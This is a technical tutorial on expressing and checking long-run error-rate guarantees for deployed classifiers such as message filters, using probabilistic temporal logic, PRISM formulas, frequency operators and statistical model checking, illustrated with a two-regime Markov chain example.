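# Checking long-run error-rate guarantees for deployed classifiers with probabilistic temporal logic and statistical model checking

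## The guarantee and the ideas needed to check it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A message filter, for example, marks each message as harmful or harmless. Once in use, a classifier makes a sequence of decisions with no planned end, and some of them are wrong. A long-run error-rate guarantee states that the share of wrong decisions will settle at or below a given figure. The guarantee examined here is that at most 1% of a message filter's decisions will be wrong in the long run. Probabilistic temporal logic is a formal language for stating such guarantees exactly. Model checking means deciding whether a system satisfies the guarantee, either by calculation on a mathematical model or by sampling the system's behaviour and applying a statistical test. The sampling approach is called statistical model checking (SMC).

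Companies already sell promises of roughly this kind. In its service level agreement for online services, Microsoft (2025) promises that its email filter will detect 99% of incoming spam, measured daily, and misjudge at most one legitimate business email per 250,000 emails processed in a month. Customers can claim back part of the fee if the filter does worse, but for missed spam only when detection is below 99% for more than a quarter of the month. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and "the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) found that phrase too vague to prevent poor reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since set templates with separate entries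 for each classifier and each reporting period. Those figures cover a month, six months or a year, but a long-run promise has no end date, so nobody can check it by waiting for the period to end and counting the errors.

### From decisions to a failure stream

The $i$-th message has content $X_i$ and a true label $Y_i$, and the filter gives it the label $f(X_i)$. Let $F_i = 1$ if the decision counts as wrong and $F_i = 0$ otherwise. A decision that counts as wrong is a failure event, and the sequence $F_1, F_2, F_3, \ldots$ is the failure stream. If only the third and seventh of the first eight decisions count as wrong, the stream begins 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

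Most of the difficulty at this stage is in defining what "counts as wrong". A filter can pass a harmful message or block a harmless one, and a single error rate covering both can mislead when harmful messages are rare. Wei and colleagues give two hate-speech posts in every 1,000 as an example of the prevalence a platform might publish. On that platform, a filter that blocked nothing would be wrong 0.2% of the time and would easily meet a guarantee of at most 1% errors. They therefore prefer to measure precision, the share of blocked items that deserved blocking, and recall, the share of harmful items that the filter caught. A failure stream can also express recall if one numbers only the harmful messages and writes a 1 for each one the filter passes.

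The denominator matters as much. Microsoft divides detected spam by all incoming spam, but divides wrongly flagged business email by all email, so the two percentages are not shares of the same total. Its agreement also excludes from the false-positive count any email that the filter delivers to the junk folder or that is mostly not in English. Microsoft's product page *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* lists the two figures without these conditions.

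Someone also has to decide what the true label is, and a vague definition can't be fixed by later mathematics. Customers who accept the agreement acknowledge that the classification of spam is "subjective", and Microsoft estimates its detection rate from evidence they send in. For the 1% promise, a failure event is any wrong decision, of either kind, judged by one fixed labelling rule. We also assume for now that every true label becomes available.

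### Three quantities that "the error rate" can mean

One meaning is the probability that a single decision fails, $P(F_i = 1)$, which can differ from message to message. This probability also depends on what is already known. The current risk is the probability that the next decision fails, given everything observed so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, average the failure probabilities of all decisions made so far and call the result the running risk. This average can differ from the fraction of decisions that actually failed.

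A run is one complete sequence of states or decisions that the system could produce, and a deployed filter produces exactly one. After $n$ decisions, the share of failures in the run is $(F_1 + \cdots + F_n)/n$, where $F_i$ is 1 if decision $i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. If this share approaches a limit as $n$ grows, the limit is the long-run failure rate. The limit may not exist. For example, if a filter alternates between stretches of pure success and pure failure, each ten times as long as the one before, its share of failures swings between about 9% and 91% forever.

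We can also consider all the runs the filter could have produced and ask for the probability that a run's share of failures ends up at or below 1%. This is a probability about a share, and people easily confuse it with the other two.

The failure probability of a single decision, the long-run failure rate, and the probability of keeping a promise that this rate stays below 1% can all differ. Suppose that one installation in ten goes wrong and nobody ever corrects it. A well-installed filter fails on 0.5% of messages and a badly installed one on 5%. Before installation, the probability that any given decision will fail is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, which is under 1%. But each customer will see a long-run rate of either 0.5% or 5%, so the probability of a run that keeps the promise is 90%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise "an error probability below 1%" even though one customer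 in ten would get a long-run rate five times the promised limit.

Without the words "in the long run", the promise might mean that the share of failures so far never exceeds 1%, and then a single failure among the first 99 messages would break it. Even a filter that fails on only 0.5% of messages, independently each time, has a 39% chance of such a failure.

### Models, formulas and two ways of checking

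A Markov chain models a system that moves step by step between states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. The definition in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) centers on a finite set of states, an initial state, and a rule that gives every state a probability distribution over its successors. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has a probability above zero. The probability that a run begins with a particular sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of the steps in that sequence. For example, suppose a working server breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step and a broken one recovers with probability 0.5. A server that starts out working then goes through "working, working, broken, working" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045.

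Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "*A* until *B*" is true of a run if *B* occurs and *A* holds at every step before it. Probabilistic versions add a threshold. In the notation of *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), a system satisfies $P_{\geq\theta}(\varphi)$ if its runs satisfy the property $\varphi$ with probability at least $\theta$. For example, one could write that, with probability at least 0.95, at most ten of the first 1,000 decisions fail. Here $\varphi$ is bounded, because the first 1,000 decisions always determine whether a run satisfies it. The long-run guarantee is unbounded, because after any finite number of decisions the limiting error rate could still be anything.

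Numerical model checking starts from an explicit model that specifies every probability. A program calculates the probability that a run satisfies the property, exactly or to a chosen precision, and compares it with the threshold. The result has no sampling error, but it applies to the real filter only as far as the model is accurate. The calculation can also become too large for the computer. Twenty components with two settings each give more than a million combined states, and Legay and Delahaye note that the algorithms need a lot of time and memory and work only for systems with particular structures.

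SMC replaces the calculation with repeated trials. A program generates many runs and records a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether the property holds. Each run is like tossing a coin whose bias is the unknown probability. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 heads in 1,000 tosses. The bias then probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but an unlucky series can never be ruled out. A stated confidence of 95% means that if one repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Budde and colleagues found that many SMC tools do not achieve their stated confidence, often because they use textbook approximations.

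SMC is attractive because it only requires running the system, however large or poorly understood it is. Its weakness for checking long-run guarantees is that every trial has to end. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of someone who tosses a coin repeatedly and wants to know the probability of eventually getting heads. The answer is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none, and no finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires extra knowledge about the system, such as a lower bound on its non-zero probabilities.

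### Independence and drift

Decisions are independent if knowing how some of them turned out does not change the probabilities for the others. They are identically distributed if the same probabilities apply to each. Statisticians usually assume both (abbreviated "i.i.d."). Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the usual way of estimating accuracy, on labelled examples held back from training, depends on deployment inputs coming independently from the same distribution as those examples. A message filter's decisions can easily fail to be independent. If a spammer sends one message to 500 people and the filter passes the first copy, it will probably pass the rest.

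Drift is a failure of identical distribution over time. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, treat each input and its label as a draw from a distribution $p_t(X, y)$ and speak of drift when that distribution changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual division by which part changes:

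- The inputs change, but not the way labels depend on them (covariate shift). People start writing longer messages, and any given message is as harmful or harmless as it was before.
- The label frequencies change, but not what each class looks like (label shift). Harmful messages become more common, and they look the same as ever.
- The relation between input and label changes (concept drift in the narrow sense). A phrase that was innocent last year is now a code word for a fraud.

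Usage varies, and Cerqueira and colleagues apply "concept drift" to all of these. The pure cases are idealisations, since changes can occur together. Podkopaev and Ramdas observe, for example, that an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations change its symptoms.

Label shift can break an error-rate guarantee even when the filter treats each class exactly as before. Suppose that a filter passes 20% of harmful messages and blocks 0.3% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages are harmful, its overall error rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.003 × 99%, or about 0.5%. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the error rate rises to about 1.3%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes the same effect for accuracy in general, which changes with class balance even when the classifier does not. But evidence of drift is not enough to show that the error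 rate has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a case in which one class falls from 70% to 30% of the inputs and a good model still performs well because the two classes are far apart.

Drift and dependence are separate properties, and either can occur without the other. Two streams of four decisions, with failures determined by rolling a fair six-sided die, show this. In the first stream, each decision gets its own roll. The first two decisions fail on a six, and the last two fail on a five or a six. The failure probability rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the stream drifts, but the decisions are independent because no roll affects another. In the second stream, a single roll determines all four decisions, which all fail on a six and all succeed otherwise. Each decision has the same failure probability, 1/6, so the stream doesn't drift, but the decisions are dependent because the first outcome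 fixes the rest. The share of failures in this stream is always 0 or 100%, never close to 1/6.

### The running example

The filter in the running example works under two regimes. It fails on 0.5% of messages in the ordinary regime and 5% in the hard regime, perhaps because senders have found wording that it handles badly. The first message arrives in the ordinary regime, and after each message the regime either stays the same or switches.

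| Regime of the present message | Chance that the decision fails | Chance that the next message is in the other regime |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The regimes form a two-state Markov chain. Within a regime, decisions fail independently of one another, and a failure does not affect when the regime switches. Failures are still dependent overall because regimes persist. If the present message is in the ordinary regime, the next decision fails with probability 0.999 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.05, or about 0.5%. If it is in the hard regime, the probability is just under 5%. For someone who cannot see the regime, a recent failure makes the hard regime more likely and so raises the estimated risk of another failure.

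Whether the switching counts as drift depends on how much the model describes. An analyst who looked only at the messages around a switch would see an abrupt change that later reverses, a pattern *CaDrift* (2026) calls recurrent concept drift. The chain includes the switches and gives them fixed probabilities, so a single model covers both regimes.

Neither regime's error rate alone shows whether the promise holds, because the promised 1% lies between the ordinary regime's 0.5% and the hard regime's 5%. A short trial would not settle the question either. Ordinary stretches last 1,000 messages on average and hard stretches 100, so a trial of the first 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of including none from the hard regime.

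Telecommunications engineers use the same two-state design, called the Gilbert–Elliott model, for transmission errors that arrive in bursts. Edgar Gilbert introduced it in 1960 and gave equations for calculating the probabilities from a recorded sequence of errors. When he tried them on an example, the sequence was too short, and one of the probabilities came out negative.

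## Writing the guarantee as a formula

A temporal-logic formula refers to a model through labels, which are statements such as "fail" that are true in some states and false in others. The running example has one state per regime, but decisions in the same regime can be correct or wrong, so "fail" is not yet simply true or false in each state. Splitting each regime by outcome gives four states (ordinary and correct, ordinary and failed, hard and correct, hard and failed), and "fail" is true in the two failed states. Each step of a run is one decision, so the share of steps spent in "fail" states is the filter's share of wrong decisions. The promise is that this share will settle at or below 1%.

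### Promises about a fixed number of decisions

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has two kinds of formula. A state formula $\varphi$ is true or false in a state, and a path formula $\psi$ is true or false of a run:

$$\varphi ::= a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi] \qquad\qquad \psi ::= X\varphi \mid \varphi\,U\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,U^{\leq k}\varphi$$

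Here $a$ is a label and $\bowtie$ is one of $<, \leq, \geq, >$. The formula $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in the next state, and $\varphi_1\,U^{\leq k}\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ holds within $k$ steps and $\varphi_1$ holds until then. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $F\varphi$, is short for "true until $\varphi$". "Always $\varphi$", written $G\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds in every state of the run. $P_{\geq p}[\psi]$ has the meaning given earlier, applied to the runs that start in a given state.

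PRISM is a widely used program for numerical model checking, and its input language includes PCTL. One example in its manual page, PRISM's *Property Specification*, is `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`, which means that more than five errors occur within the first 100 time units with probability below 0.1. A promise about the filter's first 1,000 decisions follows the same pattern:

`P>=0.95 [ G<=1000 num_errors <= 10 ]`

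The guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, the error count stays at or below 10 throughout the first 1,000 decisions. PCTL has no operator for counting, so the modeler has to add a variable, `num_errors`, that starts at 0 before the first message. The variable can stop at 11 because a higher count would not change the answer. Its 12 possible values make the model about twelve times larger.

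The formula does not constrain any decision after the 1,000th. A longer window only moves that cutoff. A formula about the share of failures at every future moment would need unbounded counters, which no finite model can hold.

PCTL can also express a promise that has no end and needs no counter:

`P>=1 [ G P<=0.01 [ X "fail" ] ]`

This means that at every moment the next decision fails with probability at most 1%, which is stricter than the original promise. The running example violates this bound on every visit to the hard regime, even if its failures average less than 1%. Formulas about what happens "infinitely often" are too weak to express a failure rate. A filter that fails on decisions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on fails infinitely often, yet its share of failures tends to zero. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011), in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model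 Checking*, therefore warn against equating "infinitely often" with "a share above zero".

### De Alfaro's argument and his experiments

Long-run averages are among the most common measures of reliability. De Alfaro (1998), in *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems*, listed throughput, average response time and mean time between failures as examples, and argued that the formal specification methods then available could express none of them. McIver gives the example of a machine that keeps working with probability at least 2/3 at each step and, once broken, recovers with probability at least 1/2. In the long run it works at least 3/5 of the time, since the worst case is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6. PCTL can express the bounds on the step-by-step probabilities but not the bound on the long-run average.

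Formulas built from "next", "until" and "always" can't express this guarantee because tracking the share of failures takes unlimited memory. An observer could track it by keeping a score, adding 99 for every failure and subtracting 1 for every correct decision. The score is above zero exactly when more than 1% of the decisions so far have failed. A long series of correct decisions can lower the score by any amount, and the observer has to remember how far, because that determines how many later failures would bring the share above 1%. Checking a formula built from those operators takes only a fixed amount of memory, however long the run. Tomita and colleagues describe an automaton that tracks a share by storing a score of this kind on a stack with no height limit.

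De Alfaro proposed extending temporal logic with "experiments", small labelled graphs that each describe a pattern of behaviour, such as a request followed by either a grant or a rejection. The system performs the experiment infinitely often, and the formula bounds the average outcome or duration. For the filter, an experiment would begin when a message arrives and end with the decision, with outcome 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The promise is then that the long-run average outcome is at most 0.01. If the experiment starts only when the message is harmful, the average becomes the share of harmful messages that the filter lets through.

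### Averages over all runs

Most users of model checkers write long-run promises with the steady-state operator S. It comes from continuous stochastic logic (CSL), a relative of PCTL for systems that run in continuous time. In PRISM the promise becomes:

`S<=0.01 [ "fail" ]`

According to the PRISM manual, this formula is true in a state if, starting from that state, the long-run probability of being in a "fail" state is at most 0.01. The formula needs no counter or time limit.

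PRISM also has rewards, which are numbers attached to states or steps. If each failure has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, `R{"failures"}<=10 [ C<=1000 ]` means that the expected number of failures in the first 1,000 steps is at most 10, and `R{"failures"}<=0.01 [ S ]` means that the long-run average per step is at most 0.01. This last formula is equivalent to the S formula. Rewards are more useful when some failures matter more than others. If a missed fraud message counts 5 and a blocked newsletter 1, the formula bounds the average harm per message. The total reward over an entire run, `R=? [ C ]`, is not useful here because it is infinite for any filter that keeps failing at a steady rate.

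S and the long-run reward both average over all possible runs. Tomita and colleagues point out that if every state can reach every other, this average equals the share of time within almost every run. Otherwise, S bounds only the expected value of that share. For example, the filter sold by the vendor in the previous section goes permanently wrong in one installation out of ten. The expected long-run rate is 0.95%, so `S<=0.01 [ "fail" ]` is true before installation, even though the bad installations break the promise.

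An analyst can repair this by putting S inside P, a combination that the manual page PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* illustrates with a group of servers. The obvious attempt is `P>=0.95 [ F S<=0.01 [ "fail" ] ]`, meaning that with probability at least 95% the run reaches a state from which the long-run rate is at most 1%. But the state before installation already meets that description, with its 0.95%, so the formula is true and catches nothing. Adding "always" closes the loophole:

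`P>=0.95 [ F G S<=0.01 [ "fail" ] ]`

A run now has to reach a point after which the long-run rate, recalculated from each new state, stays at or below 1%. Only runs with a well-installed filter do this. Their probability is 90%, so the formula is false, which is the correct result.

### Shares within a single run

A frequency operator expresses the same thing more directly, because it applies to one run at a time. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, start from linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines "next", "until" and their relatives freely in formulas about a run, and add an operator $G^p$, a relaxed version of "always". $G^p\varphi$ is true of a run if

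$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i<n : \text{the run from step } i \text{ onward satisfies } \varphi\,\}\bigr| \ \geq\ p .$$

The fraction is the share of the first $n$ steps at which $\varphi$ holds, and "lim inf" is the lower limit, explained below. The promise becomes $G^{0.99}\neg\text{fail}$, which means that at least 99% of decisions are correct in the long run. Each run either satisfies this formula or doesn't, and the analyst wants to know the probability that it does, which is 90% in the vendor's case.

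In a chain where every state can reach every other, almost all runs have the same long-run share, so the probability that a run meets the guarantee is either 0 or 1. The running example is such a chain, so S and $G^p$ are either both true or both false on it. A threshold such as "with probability at least 95%" matters only when runs can settle into different long-run behaviours.

The formula inside $G^p$ can itself describe a sequence of decisions. This is useful because a failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread out. For example, a filter that fails independently on 1% of messages and one that fails on 100 messages in a row once in every 10,000 both have a long-run failure rate of 1%. From an arbitrary starting point, the first filter gets the next 100 decisions right with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The second does so from 9,801 of every 10,000 starting points, or about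 98%. A formula with "the next 100 decisions are correct" inside $G^{0.9}$ is therefore false for the first filter and true for the second.

*Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties* (Baier, Bertrand and colleagues, LICS 2019) names two such quantities. The long-run frequency of a property is the share of steps in one run from which the property holds. If a system cycles forever through states $a$, $b$, $c$, then "$a$ until $b$" holds from $a$ and $b$ but not from $c$, so its long-run frequency is 2/3. The long-run probability is the probability that the property will hold from a given step, averaged over the steps of a run. It suits a promise to customers who join late, such as "whenever you start, you have a 90% chance of 100 correct decisions in a row". Unlike the probability of a $G^p$ formula, the long-run probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even when all states can reach one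 another.

### Which limit?

If the running share of failures never settles, "the long-run rate" could mean either its lower limit or its upper limit. The lower limit is the smallest value that the share gets arbitrarily close to infinitely often, and the upper limit is the largest such value. The two are equal when the share converges.

A filter's error rate could alternate between 0% and 2% in blocks, each twice as long as the one before. Within a 2% block, every fiftieth decision would be wrong.

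| Block | Decisions in the block | Error rate | Failures so far | Decisions so far | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 200 | 2% | 4 | 300 | 1.33% |
| 3 | 400 | 0% | 4 | 700 | 0.57% |
| 4 | 800 | 2% | 20 | 1,500 | 1.33% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 0% | 20 | 3,100 | 0.65% |
| 6 | 3,200 | 2% | 84 | 6,300 | 1.33% |
| 7 | 6,400 | 0% | 84 | 12,700 | 0.66% |

At the end of each 2% block, two thirds of all decisions so far have come from 2% blocks, so the error share is two thirds of 2%, or about 1.33%. At the end of each error-free block, the proportion from 2% blocks is close to one third, and the error share approaches 0.67%. The error share keeps swinging between these values, so a bound of 1% holds for its lower limit and fails for its upper limit.

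A customer who hears that errors will "settle at or below 1%" surely expects a bound on the upper limit of the share of failures. $G^{0.99}\neg\text{fail}$ expresses this bound, although its definition uses the lower limit. The share of correct decisions is lowest when the share of failures is highest, so a lower limit of at least 99% for correct decisions is the same as an upper limit of at most 1% for failures. In the example, the alternating filter's correct decisions have a lower limit of 98.67%, so the formula is false. An author might mistakenly write $\neg G^{0.01}\text{fail}$ instead, "it is not the case that at least 1% of decisions fail". That formula only requires the lower limit of failures to be below 1%, and the filter satisfies it.

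Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, avoid the ambiguity by using separate operators, $G_{\inf}$ for the lower limit and $G_{\sup}$ for the upper. Negation turns one into the other, so the negation of $G_{\inf}^{\geq 0.99}\neg\text{fail}$ is $G_{\sup}^{>0.01}\text{fail}$, which means that the upper limit of the failure share is above 1%. Tomita and colleagues use a single operator Q, which refers to the upper limit when the bound is "at most" and to the lower limit when it is "at least". Under their rule, "at most 1% fail" and "more than 1% fail" are both false for the alternating filter.

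Tomita and colleagues also define an alternative that avoids limits and requires the running share to stay within the bound forever from some moment on. This is slightly different from the limit-based definition. Suppose the bound is 1% and a filter fails on its first message and then on messages 100, 200, 300 and so on. Its running share is always above 1% but converges to exactly 1%, so it satisfies the limit-based definition but not the alternative.

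In a finite Markov chain, the share converges with probability 1, so the choice of limit makes no difference to the running example. It matters when someone can influence the system. A spammer who alternates between two tactics for ever longer periods could produce the doubling blocks. Drifting inputs could also produce them, since they need not follow a fixed chain.

### What a finite record can settle

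If the filter gets its first million decisions wrong and never fails again, the share of failures falls to 1% after 100 million decisions and continues towards zero. If instead the first million decisions are correct and all later ones fail, the share approaches 100%. In general, if $k$ of the first $n$ decisions failed and $m$ correct ones follow, the share is $k/(n+m)$, which tends to 0 as $m$ grows. If $m$ failures follow, it is $(k+m)/(n+m)$, which tends to 1. No finite record can therefore confirm or refute a statement about the limit alone.

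Some extra assumption has to connect the past with the future. It may be a Markov chain with known probabilities, independence, or a limit on how fast the inputs can drift. The later checks differ mainly in which of these assumptions they require.

A small change of wording can make a promise refutable. "From the 10,000th decision on, the share of failures so far never exceeds 1%" is false if the share is above 1% at the 10,000th decision or any later one. We can refute this promise from a log of the decisions, but we can't prove it that way, because a log is finite and the promise covers all future decisions. A promise about exactly the first 10,000 decisions can be both proved and refuted from a log, but it doesn't cover later decisions.

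### Rates among harmful messages

A promise about recall limits the share of harmful messages that the filter misses. The formula $G^{0.8}(\text{harmful}\rightarrow\neg\text{passed})$ can be misread as "at least 80% of harmful messages are blocked", but it counts all messages, and "if harmful, then not passed" is automatically true of every harmless one. If 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing satisfies the implication at 99% of steps and so meets the 80% bound. A specification that Forejt and colleagues give for a cluster of servers has the same problem. It requires that "if a request arrives, the server forwards it and later gets a confirmation" hold at 99% of steps. Every step without a request counts as a success, so a server with few requests could mishandle all of them and still meet the specification.

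The correct formula divides one long-run share by another. PRISM's language permits arithmetic on results, and PRISM's manual forms a conditional probability by dividing one P value by another. For the filter the corresponding expression is:

`S=? [ "harmful" & "passed" ] / S=? [ "harmful" ]`

If 1% of messages are harmful and the filter passes 20% of those, the ratio is 0.2% divided by 1%, or 20%.

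Tomita and colleagues define an operator that includes the division. The formula $Q_{\leq 0.2}\langle\text{passed}\mid\text{harmful}\rangle$ is true of a run if the upper limit of the share of "harmful" steps also labelled "passed" is at most 20%. If no harmful message arrives, the formula counts as true, whereas the ratio of two S values would be 0 divided by 0.

The ratio and the operator can give different results when runs differ. Suppose that half of all customers receive 10% harmful messages, of which the filter misses one in ten, and the other half receive 1% harmful messages, of which it misses one in two. Averaged over customers, missed harmful messages make up 0.75% of the traffic and harmful messages 5.5%, so the ratio is 13.6%. This is within a promised limit of 20%, but the filter misses 50% of harmful messages for half of the customers, so $Q_{\leq 0.2}\langle\text{passed}\mid\text{harmful}\rangle$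 holds with a probability of only one half. The ratio weights customers by how many harmful messages they receive, which is reasonable for a platform's overall statistics but misleading as a promise to each customer.

### Rolling windows and series of fixed length

The people who run a deployed filter usually watch its recent decisions. Past-time temporal logic suits this monitoring because its operators refer to earlier steps ("in the previous step", "at some time before", "ever since"), and a program can update the truth values of its formulas as each decision comes in. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, notes that "a drift alarm fires within $k$ steps" fits this logic, while a bound on the false-positive rate over a rolling window does not. The plain version of the logic is Boolean, so its formulas can combine true and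 false values but cannot count how many were true.

For a fixed window, a formula can encode the count by listing cases. "At most one failure in any 100 consecutive decisions" means that no failure has another failure among the 99 decisions before it, and a formula can list those 99 positions as alternatives. Listing cases for "at most ten failures in any 1,000" would mean excluding every set of eleven positions, of which there are more than $10^{25}$. Much shorter encodings exist, but they in effect build a counter out of Boolean parts. A false-positive rate is harder to encode because its denominator, the number of harmless messages in the window, changes as the window moves. Kekatos and colleagues recommend a first-order temporal logic with aggregation, which can count and sum, or a stream-processing language that computes with numbers.

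Many contracts cover a set period instead, and then the interesting question halfway through is whether the target is still within reach. Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events*, designed their logic LTLFS for this. Its models are series of a known length $n$, and after $m$ steps two of its operators count in different ways:

- $\Box_q\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ held in at least a share $q$ of the $m$ steps so far.
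- $\circledcirc_q\,\varphi$ is true if the steps at which $\varphi$ held so far already make up a share $q$ of all $n$ steps.

Suppose the promise is at most 100 failures in a series of 10,000 decisions, and 60 of the first 2,000 have failed. The share so far is 3%, so $\Box_{0.03}\,\text{fail}$ is true and the filter's failure rate looks three times as high as promised. But those 60 failures are only 0.6% of the full series, and the promise is kept if at most 40 of the remaining 8,000 decisions fail. At the 101st failure, $\circledcirc_{0.0101}\,\text{fail}$ becomes true and the promise can no longer be kept.

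A target can be attainable but unlikely to be met. In an example by Antonelli and colleagues, an image generator has to produce three men and three women in six pictures, and its first three pictures all show men. If each new picture shows a woman with probability 25%, independently of the others, the chance of meeting the target is 1 in 64. If the fourth picture also shows a man, the chance falls to zero.

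LTLFS fits the filter imperfectly. Some of its operators compare the series with a target that the final frequency must match exactly, while the filter's guarantee only sets a maximum. Its operator for predicting the next outcome treats all completions of the series that match the target as equally probable, a poor assumption when failures come in bursts. The length of the series also has to be known in advance, but the number of messages that will arrive in a month is not. A contract that counts in blocks of 10,000 messages would avoid that last problem.

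### What a program can decide

Forejt and Krčál proved that, for Markov chains, a program can compute the probability of any formula in their logic, with any nesting of $G^p$, with the same theoretical complexity as for ordinary LTL. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the model and doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The doubly exponential growth matters little for $G^{0.99}\neg\text{fail}$, which is about as short as a formula can be.

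A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with choices. In each state somebody picks an action, which fixes the probabilities of the next state. The running example becomes a decision process if a spammer decides when to change tactics. A long-run rate then depends on the strategy behind the choices, so PRISM, according to its manual, supports S only for Markov chains. A P bound on a decision process has to hold under every strategy. *Steady-State Temporal Logic*, a 2021 draft, adds to LTL an operator that requires a long-run share to lie in an interval, then uses integer linear programming to search for a strategy that meets the requirement.

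Strategies can need unlimited memory. Forejt and Krčál describe a service that must go down for maintenance infinitely often and still answer queries with a long-run frequency of 100%. Maintenance at regular intervals takes up a fixed share of the time, so it misses the target. Doing maintenance at the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th opportunity and so on meets the target, but requires counting ever more opportunities. They show how to decide whether a suitable strategy exists when all frequency bounds are 100%.

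Forejt and colleagues then covered arbitrary bounds, provided that no "until" appears inside an "always" or frequency operator. The 1% promise meets this condition. To check it, one computes the highest probability with which any spammer strategy can violate it, that is, satisfy $G_{\sup}^{>0.01}\text{fail}$. If that probability is at most 5%, the promise holds with probability at least 95% whatever the spammer does.

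More complicated properties quickly become hard to check. Baier and colleagues gave an exponential-time method for finding the best long-run probability of "$a$ until $b$" in a decision process, and showed that comparing this value with a threshold is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. They left open whether the best value is computable for the broader class of properties that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to establish.

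Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, explained part of the difficulty. They took a fixed formula with a combination of labels and "until" properties inside a frequency operator, and asked whether some strategy satisfies it with probability 1. A general method for answering this question would also solve the Skolem problem, the problem of deciding whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence, such as the Fibonacci sequence, ever reaches zero. Mathematicians had been trying for decades to determine whether any algorithm can solve that problem. When the operator contains a single "until", an algorithm can answer the same question in exponential time.

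One can also relax "until" itself, so that "$a$ until $b$" requires $a$ to hold at only a given share of the steps before $b$, but this is riskier still. Forejt and Krčál left the relaxed operator out of their logic because earlier authors had shown that it makes most of the interesting questions undecidable.

### From promise to formula

The table uses PRISM's syntax where PRISM has a suitable operator. In the other rows, $\Pr$ is the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

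| Promise | Formula |
|---|---|
| With probability at least 95%, at most 10 of the first 1,000 decisions fail | `P>=0.95 [ G<=1000 num_errors <= 10 ]` |
| The expected number of failures in the first 1,000 decisions is at most 10 | `R{"failures"}<=10 [ C<=1000 ]` |
| The next decision never has more than a 1% chance of failing | `P>=1 [ G P<=0.01 [ X "fail" ] ]` |
| Averaged over all possible runs, at most 1% of decisions fail in the long run | `S<=0.01 [ "fail" ]` |
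| Averaged over all possible runs, the long-run harm per message is at most 0.02 | `R{"harm"}<=0.02 [ S ]` |
| With probability at least 95%, at most 1% of decisions in the customer's own run fail in the long run | $\Pr(G_{\inf}^{\geq 0.99}\neg\text{fail}) \geq 0.95$, in the notation of Forejt and colleagues |
| With probability at least 95%, the filter misses at most 20% of the harmful messages in the customer's own run | $\Pr(Q_{\leq 0.2}\langle\text{passed}\mid\text{harmful}\rangle) \geq 0.95$, with the operator of Tomita and colleagues |
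| A customer who joins late has at least a 90% chance of 100 correct decisions in a row | Long-run probability of "the next 100 decisions are correct" at least 0.9, as Baier and colleagues define it |
| A limit of 100 failures in a series of 10,000 decisions is still attainable | $\neg\circledcirc_{0.0101}\,\text{fail}$, in LTLFS |
| At most 10 of the latest 1,000 decisions failed, at every moment | A count over the window, in a temporal logic with aggregation or a stream language |

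## Computing the long-run error rate from a model

If an analyst knows every probability in a Markov chain, a program can calculate the long-run failure rate without sampling any runs, mostly by solving linear equations. When one of the components is a classifier, finding those probabilities is harder than calculating the failure rate from them.

### The calculation

1. Find the closed classes. Draw an arrow for every transition with a probability above zero. A closed class is a set of states that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. Every run of a finite chain ends up in one of them with probability 1.
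2. For each closed class $B$, calculate the probability $x(s)$ of ending up there from each state $s$. It is 1 inside $B$ and 0 inside every other closed class. Elsewhere it is the average over the possible next states, $x(s)=\sum_t P(s,t)\,x(t)$, where $P(s,t)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$.
3. Find the stationary distribution $\pi_B$ of each class, the long-run share of time that a run spends in each of its states. The shares add up to 1 and satisfy $\pi_B(t)=\sum_s \pi_B(s)\,P(s,t)$, which means that runs enter each state as often as they leave it.
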